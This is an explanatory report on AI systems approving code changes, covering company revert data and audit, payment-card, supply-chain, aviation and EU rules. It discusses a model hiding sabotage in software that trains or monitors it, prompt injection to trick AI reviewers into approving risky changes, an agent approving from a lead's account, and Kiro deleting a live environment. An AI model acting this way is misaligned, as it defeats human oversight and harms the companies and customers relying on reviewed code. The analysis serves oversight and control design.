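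Deliberate sabotage would also be much harder to measure than ordinary mistakes, which cause bugs that somebody eventually notices. A model hiding a flaw would choose one that reviewers were unlikely to find and that caused no visible failure, so it wouldn't show up in the revert rate or in tests based on past incidents. Sabotage is a remote concern for the wording of a menu in Claude Code, but a more reasonable one for software that trains or monitors Claude. Anthropic has a good reason to have people read changes to that software, even if they almost never find a bug that Claude missed. They would need to read the code itself, because a summary by Claude would leave them relying on the model they were supposed to be checking.

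## Vercel and Intercom let AI approve, and Amazon added a senior sign-off

Companies that don't make their own AI models have also begun to let AI approve code changes. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Intercom, which makes customer-service software, have both published figures on the results. In March 2026, by contrast, after a run of outages, Amazon reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off any change made with AI's help. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

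Vercel, Intercom and two smaller companies reported their own figures, and each company gains from good results. Vercel and the development-tools company Ona sell AI tools of the kind they tested, and Intercom sells an AI agent for customer service. Engineering blogs also help companies recruit.

### How Vercel sorts changes

The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* puts the average wait between "ready for review" and merging at 29 hours. People approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

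Vercel divides code review into agreeing on what to build and how, and confirming that the result works. It argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only the second, which AI can do.

Vercel built a classifier that uses Google's Gemini model to label each change high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high-risk and always need human review. Styling, documentation, tests, restructured code and features that are still switched off are low-risk. The model must quote lines from the change and give its reasons before it chooses a label, which makes it harder for a reassuring title to mislead it. Regardless of the label, a person must review any change that touches 100 or more files or any file with a designated owner.

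Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier labelled changes in the background while engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Then it posted each label with its reasons and a link for disputing it. Finally, it began approving low-risk changes. GitHub's branch protection counts that approval as the required one, so the change can merge without a human reviewer, though authors can still ask for one. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the engineers turned against the experiment.

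Vercel says an agent "reviews" these changes, but in the step it describes, the agent judges how much harm a change could do, not whether the code is correct. The classifier could correctly label a change as styling and approve it even if it contains an obvious mistake.

The classifier also mislabels 8% of security changes as low-risk, and these may merge without a person reading them unless the files have an owner. Attackers could try to cause such errors with hidden instructions. Vercel strips invisible characters from what the model reads, gives it no tools, and never lets it approve changes from unknown authors. The worst case is that an attacker gets a high-risk change labeled low-risk and approved, which is more serious than the worst case Vercel describes, one low-risk change getting approved.

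### What Vercel's revert figures can show

| Changes | Number | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, no human review | 671 | 0 |
| Low-risk, with human review | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |
| All changes before the experiment | Not given | 1.7% |

Only the first two rows can be fairly compared. The 1.7% includes risky changes, so comparing it with the rate for unreviewed changes would repeat the selection problem in Meta's figures. Even the comparison between the first two rows wasn't randomised, because authors and teams chose whether to have a review, and authors with doubts were probably more likely to ask for one.

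There were also only two reverts. If human review made no difference, there would still be about a 19% chance of both falling in the reviewed group. To reliably detect whether review cuts reverts from 0.4% to 0.2%, Vercel would need roughly 12,000 changes in each group.

Still, Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes is unlikely to exceed 0.6%. Even if the rate were that high and a human reviewer would have stopped every one of those changes, Vercel would pay about $8,300 to prevent one revert, at the hypothetical cost of $50 per review used earlier. That is too much for a colour change or a page of documentation.

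Counting reverts misses some of what a reviewer contributes. People formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, which would be about six of the 671. Those requests could have been about anything from a clumsy sentence to a bug that users put up with.

The headline figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with Vercel's report that 43% of low-risk changes still got a voluntary human review. Even if the classifier had rated every change low-risk, only 57% could have merged without human review. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may be a share of low-risk changes rather than of all changes.

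Vercel hoped that reviewers with fewer changes to read would do better on the risky ones. Their load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. But the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped, by Vercel's measure, fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. Reviewers did raise security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, though the label may have prompted this by warning them that a change affected security. Vercel dates the figure to "stage 2". If that means the phase with visible labels, the increase came before AI had approved anything.

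Only one rollback during the experiment followed an incident. It reversed a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had marked high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved. A classifier can send a dangerous change to a human reviewer, but the reviewer may still miss the problem.

Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a type of audit report on a company's controls that business customers often ask to see. It argues that such frameworks require a consistent process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes, but don't specifically require a colleague to read them. It also says its records have improved, because 52% of human approvals used to come with no explanation and every change now has a written risk assessment. The records are more complete, but rating a change low-risk doesn't show that anyone checked whether it was correct. Vercel's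 own head of governance helped design the system, and the company quotes no outside auditor.

### Intercom's agent, and a comparison that doesn't fit

Intercom's AI does look for defects. The company's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that it splits a review among separate agents. One checks whether the description states the problem clearly, another checks whether the code does what the description says, and others look for logical errors, safety problems and known bad patterns. They also trace a change's effects through the rest of the codebase. The system won't approve large changes, which gives engineers a reason to split them up.

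In tests on old changes, the AI objected to a single line of new wording on a screen. The engineers took this for a false alarm until they found that the wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a similar catch at Customer.io, which makes marketing software. A developer needs to send a user's ID and recent activity to an outside service, and picks a data object that contains them. The object also contains the user's name and email address, so the code would export personal data without failing any test. The AI traces the object's contents and passes the change to a person. Companies choose their best catches for blog posts, but someone reading only the changed lines would probably miss these defects.

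Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 changes, and its engineers reverted none of those that AI approved. By the time Intercom published its post, AI alone was approving 19.2% of all pull requests in the company's two main codebases. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, the AI system approved 497 changes that Claude had written.

The post's most striking figures are revert rates:

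| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend code | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend code | 0.22% | 2.00% |

These revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code and don't show who approved it, though Intercom presents them as a contrast between its automated pipeline and code that people wrote and approved. Agents drive over 93% of its pull requests, while AI alone approves 19.2%. Even if agents wrote every change that AI approved, people must have approved about four in five of the agents' changes. The low revert rate for AI-written code is therefore mostly the result of AI writing combined with human approval. People may also be keeping the hardest changes for themselves, which would raise their revert rate however carefully they worked.

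The pilot addresses the question more directly but is too small to answer it. At a revert rate of 0.53%, about six in ten batches of 100 changes would contain no reverts. If AI approval had doubled that rate, about a third of batches would still contain none. Customer.io's claim of zero production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes also rests on too small a sample. About one in 600 ordinary changes at Meta caused an incident, so 500 mostly routine changes could easily cause none, whoever approved them.

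Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This is bound to be true at a company where a person must approve every change, and like Sashiko's test, it leaves out the defects that reviewers stopped.

Intercom goes further than Vercel on compliance. It brought in its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system, and says Schellman confirmed that the process and its records meet the requirements of SOC 2 and several other standards. The engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it and is expected to watch it go live. New code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after merging, so the author will usually still be at their desk.

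### Ona keeps a person at the merge button

At Ona, an AI agent reviews every change and can approve the low-risk ones, but a person always presses merge (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*).

A change qualifies only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch six sensitive areas: the formats that programs use to exchange data, database structure, infrastructure and build settings, login and permissions, audit logs, and monitoring. Engineers can't label their own work low-risk. Replacing the AI model counts as a policy change, which is sensible because a new model may miss different things. The size limit is generous, given that the median change at Google was 24 lines.

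Ona got the idea partly because its engineers accepted 88% of the agent's review comments. That is a good reason to trust the agent's comments, but approval depends on whether the agent missed any problems. Ona's other preparation was better. For two weeks it tracked the changes that human reviewers approved without adding anything else, and it based the policy on those.

The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the median time to get a change out fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1. Stark also reports that the number of merged changes tripled with roughly the same staff. Some of that increase may come from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces, which the policy encourages. Ona gives no figures on reverts or incidents, so its results show only that the process became faster.

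The final click adds almost no delay, because engineers are still thinking about the change when the approval arrives and merge it straight away. It ensures that somebody chose to release the change at that moment and is probably around if it fails. It also records who merged the change and when, and Ona treats the merge as the approval event for SOC 2. But it does little to catch defects, because the person clicking will often be the author, who has already decided that the change is good and may merge without reading the AI's comment. At Ona, a person still decides when to release the code, but a second person no longer reviews low-risk changes.

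### What happened at Amazon

The first of the disputed incidents happened in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to a February 2026 Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have happened with any tool, and that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions.

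In March, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about this and other incidents. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and, according to the newspaper, also contained the senior sign-off rule. Amazon published a rebuttal and says the newspaper has since corrected some of its claims.

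| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AWS incidents linked to AI coding tools | At least two | One limited event, caused by user error |
| Retail outages | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a trend | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need it for AI-assisted changes | It introduced no new approval requirements |

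In the one retail incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a broader denial of the sign-off rule: Amazon said junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Some internal documents seem to conflict with Amazon's account. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the note before the meeting. They may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, planned to add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of the shop. So Amazon probably did tighten some checks, but the evidence for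 the sign-off rule is a document whose meaning the company disputes. Amazon confirms only one new human check, "mandatory peer review for production access", which it added after the December incident.

### Would a senior engineer have caught the faults?

In the December case, almost any engineer, senior or not, would have objected to deleting a live environment if they had seen the plan. But Kiro was acting on a running system, so a rule about approving code before it merges might never have applied. Peer review of production access would fit better, as would permissions that stop the tool from deleting anything important.

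The wiki case is less clear. A senior engineer might well have known that the page was out of date, and that kind of knowledge makes a second person valuable, but they would have needed to know that the advice came from that page. If the engineer making the change hadn't mentioned the wiki, a reviewer would have seen only a plausible instruction. Since no AI had written any code, the engineer making the change might not have thought of it as AI-assisted.

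Amazon has said only that a faulty software deployment caused the six-hour outage, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a reviewer would have spotted the fault.

A sign-off rule like the one reported would also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. Ona's engineers each produced 10.8 pull requests a week before AI began approving them. If a senior engineer signed off for five such colleagues and spent 15 minutes on each change, the work would take 13.5 hours a week. The rule would also base extra approval on the author's rank instead of the change's risk. A junior engineer would need a senior's approval to change a button's colour, while a senior could change the payment system with only the usual review. That review may be too lenient if reviewers favour senior authors, as they did in the Microsoft experiment.

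Eric Brandwine, one of Amazon's own security executives, is sceptical of frequent human approvals. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he predicts that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, and would reserve human approval for cases that absolutely need it. Anthropic found the same kind of decline in its test with dangerous commands.

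Brandwine would instead give each agent its own identity, so that the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a particular person. Hembree (2026) explains in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that this person is responsible if the agent's script causes an outage. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth more to customers who don't have to approve each step.

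### Why the companies moved in different directions

The companies were solving different problems. Vercel, Intercom and Ona had queues of changes waiting for approval, while Amazon had outages. If the reports are right, Amazon meant its extra checks mainly for the most critical parts of its shop. Vercel also keeps human review for its most critical code, so one company could use both policies.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how much a failure costs. Amazon loses an enormous amount in sales when its checkout is down for six hours. Most of the changes that AI approves at Vercel couldn't do comparable damage, so even a reviewer who prevented a revert every 167 changes might not be worth paying for there. The same reviewer would be well worth paying for on Amazon's checkout code.

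Ease of rollback matters for the same reason. Intercom can undo most mistakes before many customers notice, but reverting code doesn't restore a deleted environment. So even a company that merges most of its code without asking a person has a reason to ask one before an irreversible action.

Good tests should also make AI approval safer, but none of the companies reports how many defects its tests catch, so we can't tell whether those that automated more had better tests. Customer.io's policy gives tests a sensible role. Bates explains that the system rates a change's complexity and risk before it considers the tests. Good tests increase confidence in a change to 15 files, but the change still counts as complex.

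Customers' expectations are the hardest factor to measure. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, says somebody has to catch the model's mistakes, especially in regulated industries and safety-critical systems. "You can't say to the regulator, oh, AI made a mistake," he says in *Amazon's CTO on how developers can ride the AI-powered coding wave* (Nolan, 2026). A shopper who can't check out is unlikely to care whether a person approved the faulty change, but a bank that runs on AWS may well ask, because it has to explain its suppliers' failures to its regulator. Vercel and Intercom also sell to businesses, which is presumably why both wrote at length about SOC 2.

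## Audit, payment-card, supply-chain and aviation rules on who may approve

SOC 2, the audit standard that Vercel and Intercom had to satisfy, is one of several sets of rules on how organisations change their software. Many of these rules draw on segregation of duties, which accountants used long before code review existed. A clerk who can both add a supplier and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay themselves. If someone else has to approve the payment, the clerk needs an accomplice. The second person may also notice an honest mistake, such as an extra zero on an invoice.

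Software offers the same opportunities for fraud. The developer who fixed the online shop's refunds, or a thief with that developer's password, could have added a line that sent the leftover fractions of a cent to their own account, along with tests that pass. A second approver is therefore there to catch fraud and stolen accounts as well as mistakes, but the evidence on AI reviewers is almost entirely about mistakes.

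Suppose a company listed on a US stock exchange runs a payment service that stores card numbers. One AI writes a change to how the service calculates refunds, a second AI approves it, and it merges without a person reading it. Four sets of rules could apply: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on listed companies' accounts; SOC 2; PCI DSS, the security standard for card data; and SLSA, a framework for showing how software was made. A fifth, DO-178C, covers aircraft software, so the last row of the table is about the same arrangement for code that helps fly a plane.

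| Rule | What it requires | The AI-approved change |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Evidence that financial controls work | Unclear, depends on the auditor |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Evidence of an approval process | Can pass |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Two people besides the author, but only if people review the code | Doesn't apply, though another PCI DSS rule may block the change |
| SLSA source track, Level 4 | Two people | Fails, unless an exception for robots covers it |
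| DO-178C | A second person or a qualified tool | Fails, unless the company qualifies the AI reviewer |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditor's sample

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's reports. The Act matters to the payment service because a wrong refund calculation, repeated a million times, puts a wrong number in the accounts, though the Act never mentions code review.

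The auditors' own rules apply more directly to the merge decision. Auditing Standard 2201, from the US body that oversees listed companies' auditors, covers controls over program changes where the accounts depend on software. In a typical test, the auditor picks perhaps 25 changes from a list of every change that went live during the year. For each one, they look for a record of testing and approval, and check that the developer couldn't have released it alone. If 5% of changes had skipped approval, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 72% of the time.

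The test shows much less about whether anyone read the code. At Bashi AI, a coding agent submitted 86 approvals from the technical lead's account, and an auditor looking only at GitHub's records would have seen a colleague's approval every time.

Neither the Act nor the auditing standard requires a person to approve each merge, so the AI's approval could count as an automated control. Auditors generally like such controls because software doesn't get tired or forget. Under the standard, an auditor who has tested an automated control once can often rely on that test in later years if the control hasn't changed. That works for a fixed rule, such as one that rejects any refund larger than the original payment, but it works badly for an AI reviewer, which may judge the same code change differently on two runs and whose maker may replace the model. An auditor would probably want a record of which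 model and instructions were used to review each code change, and new tests whenever either was updated.

The company could also point to a control that doesn't depend on reading code, such as comparing each day's refunds with the bank's records. Meta avoids the argument by excluding code covered by the Act from automatic approval.

Suppliers such as payment companies face a similar problem, because customers use the suppliers' figures in their own accounts. Those customers rely on a SOC 1 report, which covers a supplier's controls over such figures. KPMG has offered companies a session on how suppliers' use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations.

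### SOC 2 requires a process

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria. Under criterion CC8.1 in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion doesn't specify who in the company approves them. Its accompanying "points of focus" describe what suitable controls might look like, and the one on approval describes only a process for approving changes before implementation. A compliance vendor can read this point loosely. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, for example, matches it with three automated checks on database settings.

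Accounting firms describe the latest revision differently. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says the criteria stayed the same and the two new points of focus on change management concern software patches and resilience. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses segregation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Both can be right, because the AICPA also reworded existing points of focus, and the one on deployment now recommends preventing any one user from developing and releasing code alone. But EY notes that a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus.

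The AI-approved change can therefore pass the audit, as Intercom's process did. But a company has to follow the process it has described. If its policy still promises that a colleague reviews every change, the auditor will find that the payment change broke that policy, however good the AI's review was.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft update to the SOC 2 criteria, with new points of focus on AI governance, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027.

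The draft cuts the total number of criteria from 61 to 50 but increases those for change management from one to three. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, sees this as a sign of more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and so benefits when companies prepare early. Neither Umesh nor Fitzgerald mentions a rule on whether an AI may approve a change, and the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI.

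### PCI DSS is strictest with companies that use human reviewers

PCI DSS applies to businesses that handle card data, and the card companies enforce it through contracts. The current version, 4.0.1, added no new requirements to the 2022 text, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*.

PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if people review a company's own software before release. The reviewer must know how to review code and write it securely, and can't be the author. Management must also review and approve the change. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed* reproduces the text. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* adds that "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a change written by a person needs three people.

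WithPCI's copy of the broader requirement, 6.2.3, allows automated review in place of human review. Requirement 6.2.3.1, which makes a company with a human reviewer get a manager's approval as well, doesn't apply if an AI does all the reviewing. The drafters were probably thinking of scanning tools, but the wording doesn't exclude a language model.

The AI-approved payment change must also meet requirement 6.5.1, under which "authorized parties" must approve any change to a live system and document that approval. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, evidently thinks an AI can't be an authorised party. Its *AI Principles* argues that an AI can't accept responsibility and so shouldn't give management-level approvals. AI may write, test and deploy software, but the whole process "should not be fully automated". The Council also recommends logging what each AI does and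 making one named person responsible for its actions.

These principles are guidance, and they allow an AI to inform an approval decision and carry it out afterwards. For security patches, the Council accepts anything from a responsible person's blanket approval to their separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. The company could argue that a manager who approved its policy on refund changes had approved this change too. An assessor might accept that argument for a change to the wording of a receipt, but a change to refund amounts is harder to compare with routine patching.

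The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) describes AI as a tool that can help review documents, while the human assessor remains responsible for the result.

### SLSA counts people

SLSA is a voluntary framework that lets users of a program check how its makers produced it. Version 1.2 added a source track with four levels, which covers how code gets into a repository. At Level 3, an organisation enforces the controls it has declared, so the payment company could meet this part of the standard with a rule that an AI must approve every change. At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to each change, and SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human with the organisation's permission to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers, and they must also agree to any edit made during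 the review.

A change that no person has read fails this requirement. The stated aim is to stop one person from making changes that subvert the organisation's intent, so a more accurate AI reviewer wouldn't help. SLSA (2025) shows three contributors still adding the two-party level to the draft in April 2025, when coding agents were already in use, so the wording doesn't predate AI-written code.

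The one exception is that an organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule. Examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The robot may act only in defined situations and only if its identity and code "cannot be unilaterally influenced".

A coding agent fits this description poorly, because it is built to do what one developer tells it. The AI that approves changes fits it better if no single person can edit its instructions, but the text it reads can still influence it, and the author of a change controls much of that text. SLSA lets each organisation decide whether to grant the exemption, but a customer who saw "Level 4" would reasonably assume that two people had looked at the code.

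Some developers are building the requirement for human approval into their tools. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration in which a set number of approvers must agree before an AI-assisted change merges, nobody can merge their own work alone, and a record of the review stays attached to the code.

### DO-178C lets a tool replace a person

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that aircraft makers normally follow to get software certified. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and developers must meet 30 of them "with independence". For verification, this means that someone other than the developer does the checking, although the definition also allows a tool to do the equivalent of the human check. At the two most critical levels, the independence requirement applies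 to checking that source code does what its detailed requirements specify.

Of the five rules, only DO-178C explicitly accepts a machine as equivalent to an independent human check. But if a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, the company must first qualify the tool by writing down exactly what it should detect, then showing that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it. The requirements are stricter if the company also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other checks.

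That is manageable for a program that looks for one precisely defined fault. An AI reviewer's written requirement would be something like "finds any code that departs from its requirements", but the best reviewer in Chenyang Yang and colleagues' test missed about 28 of every 100 bugs. The company would also have to reconsider the qualification whenever the model changed.

Human reviewers don't have to demonstrate a detection rate, so requiring one for an AI reviewer seems unfair. But certification doesn't rest on any single review, since flight software is also tested extensively against its requirements. The company may find it easier to have an AI write a formal proof and qualify only the proof checker, since a supplement to DO-178C accepts formal proofs for some objectives.

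### Who counts as a second party

None of the five rules settles whether two copies of one model count as two parties. The question doesn't matter under SLSA, because neither copy is a person. Under the other rules, the answer depends on what the second party is supposed to prevent. A second copy helps catch mistakes, but often less than a different model does, as Song's experiment with planted errors suggested. Protection against fraud depends on who controls the two AIs. Models from different companies give little protection if one engineer writes the instructions for both, while two copies of Claude may give more if each has its own account and the code author's team can't change the reviewer's instructions.

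A company could check its own set-up by asking whether one person, or a thief with that person's password, could get a change merged without anyone else's agreement. In the payment example, the developer who prompts the first AI could do this if they can also edit the second AI's instructions. If they can't, they can still try to fool the second AI with text hidden in the code.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the thief has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The thief could also rehearse on a private copy of the same model, which isn't possible with a colleague. Limiting the number of attempts would help, and so would telling a person whenever the AI rejects something that looks like an attack.

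Letting the developer who prompted the author AI approve its code would defeat the purpose of PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, though a literal reading may allow it because the AI wrote the code and the developer is a different individual. A dishonest developer could ask the AI to divert the leftover cents, then approve the result as an independent reviewer. If the developer misunderstood how refunds should work, the code will match that misunderstanding and look correct to them.

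SLSA avoids the question of who counts as the author by requiring two people, the developer and someone else. Under DO-178C, the person directing the AI would most naturally count as the developer, though the definition predates such tools. Treating the person who prompts the AI as the author is the safer policy under all of these rules.

### Are the rules out of date?

Parts of these rules make little sense. PCI DSS requires a manager's approval when a person reviews a payment change, but drops that requirement when an AI does the whole review. Auditors may also be slow to adapt. A tired engineer's recorded approval fits easily into their tests, while a detailed AI review needs explaining, even if it was more likely to find the bug.

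Someone can accept that AI finds more bugs than people do and still defend requiring human approval. Studies of AI reviewers mostly measure how often they catch accidental defects and errors that researchers planted. A thief can keep looking for a change that the reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful, and an AI that catches 99% of accidental defects could still approve that change every time.

If a human must approve the change, the thief has to deceive a second person, who may wonder why a colleague is suddenly editing the code that chooses where refunds go. This protection depends on how carefully that person reviews the change. Someone who approves everything within a minute is unlikely to stop the theft. The record of the approval might help investigators later, but the money would already be gone.

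An AI reviewer also has some advantages against fraud, because it can't take a bribe and has no job to lose if it refuses a senior manager. At WorldCom, executives pressed accounting staff into making false entries, and segregation of duties is least effective against that kind of collusion. However, whoever controls the AI's instructions could tell it to approve a fraudulent change without needing to bribe it.

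An organization could respond to both arguments by requiring two people to approve any change to the AI reviewer's model, instructions or permissions, then letting the AI approve ordinary code by itself. This borrows SLSA's condition for trusted robots. It wouldn't satisfy Level 4 without an exemption, and the payment company would still have good reason to have a second person read any change to the code that controls where money goes, because a thief would most want to alter that code.

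## European law: human oversight, meaningful control and liability

Under SLSA, two approvals count the same whether the reviewers read the change for an hour or approved it within ten seconds. Under European law on AI and personal data, it also matters whether the person could understand the decision and change it. These rules seldom apply directly to merge decisions, but they help in judging whether a human merge gate gives anyone real control. Product liability law covers much more software, and liability under it hardly depends on who approved a change.

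### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices must. Or it can have one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants.

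Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Take software that ranks job applicants. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
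- interpret a ranking correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software at all
- stop the software, with a button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The recruiter doesn't have to approve every ranking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on penalties and AI oversight, summarises the duty as requiring "that a human be able to override", not that a human be present. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained people with enough authority, according to the same paper.

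The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a wrong match may lead to an arrest without two people having confirmed it.

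The two people may include the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanation as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. SLSA similarly lets the developer count as one of its two people. The word "separately" sets a stricter standard than most code review, where a second reviewer can usually see that the first has already approved.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

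### When the AI Act reaches a merge decision

Article 14 covers high-risk systems in use, and an ordinary AI code reviewer isn't one. The amended Act also narrows the definition of "safety component" to include only systems whose makers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union excludes systems that only do quality control unrelated to safety. A tool sold for finding bugs in a shopping site is well outside this definition.

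The listed uses include safety components in the management and operation of water, gas and electricity supplies, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Suppose a water company buys an AI to stop dangerous software updates from reaching its pumps. The AI reads code, but its purpose is to protect people, so its maker would have more trouble arguing that it isn't high-risk.

Some companies might also use their AI reviewer to judge the developers. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the draft guidelines include tools that assess workers' performance as examples for the employment category. If a company ranked its engineers by how many defects the AI found in their code, Article 14 could apply to the rankings, but it still wouldn't determine who may merge the code.

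Companies that make high-risk systems have a more direct obligation under *Article 17*. They must keep a written quality management system, with procedures for handling modifications, verifying the design, and testing before, during and after development. They also need an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. How they meet these requirements should be proportionate to the company's size.

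Nothing in that list requires a person to approve each code change. The maker of the applicant-ranking software could let an AI approve low-risk changes if its procedures provided for this and named the people responsible for the arrangement. An inspector could reasonably ask how the company knows the AI reviewer works, and the company would need evidence beyond the model's general reputation.

Article 14 still limits what the company may merge. If a change hid the button that lets recruiters override a ranking, the product would no longer meet the requirement, even if two senior engineers had approved it.

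### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. Governments could promise to involve a person in every attack, but the group argued that someone who only pressed a button whenever a computer prompted them wouldn't have control in any serious sense.

Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that meaningful human control has wide support as a principle for governing autonomous weapons, but that people still disagree about what it involves.

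In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

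Neither condition requires a person at the final step. The online shop might promise never to refund less than the customer paid. The merge process tracks the shop's reasons, even when no person reads the code, if it reliably blocks code that would break this promise and would behave differently if the shop changed its policy. An engineer who approves every change but can't tell which ones break the promise adds nothing to the tracking.

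The tracing condition can fail even when the record contains a name. The person named has to understand the system well enough to be held responsible fairly, and the engineer with two minutes per change may not. This is a possible case of the moral crumple zone described earlier. The manager who chose the AI, set the workload and knew the error rate may meet the condition better, although their name isn't on the approval.

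### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank's automatic rejection of a loan application may fall under this rule. The obvious way for the bank to avoid the rule is to have an employee click "confirm" on each rejection.

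European regulators anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. An organisation can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and a person who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. The guidelines, which Green also quotes, require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The UK regulator has likewise written that a decision can still be solely automated after a person has rubber-stamped it.

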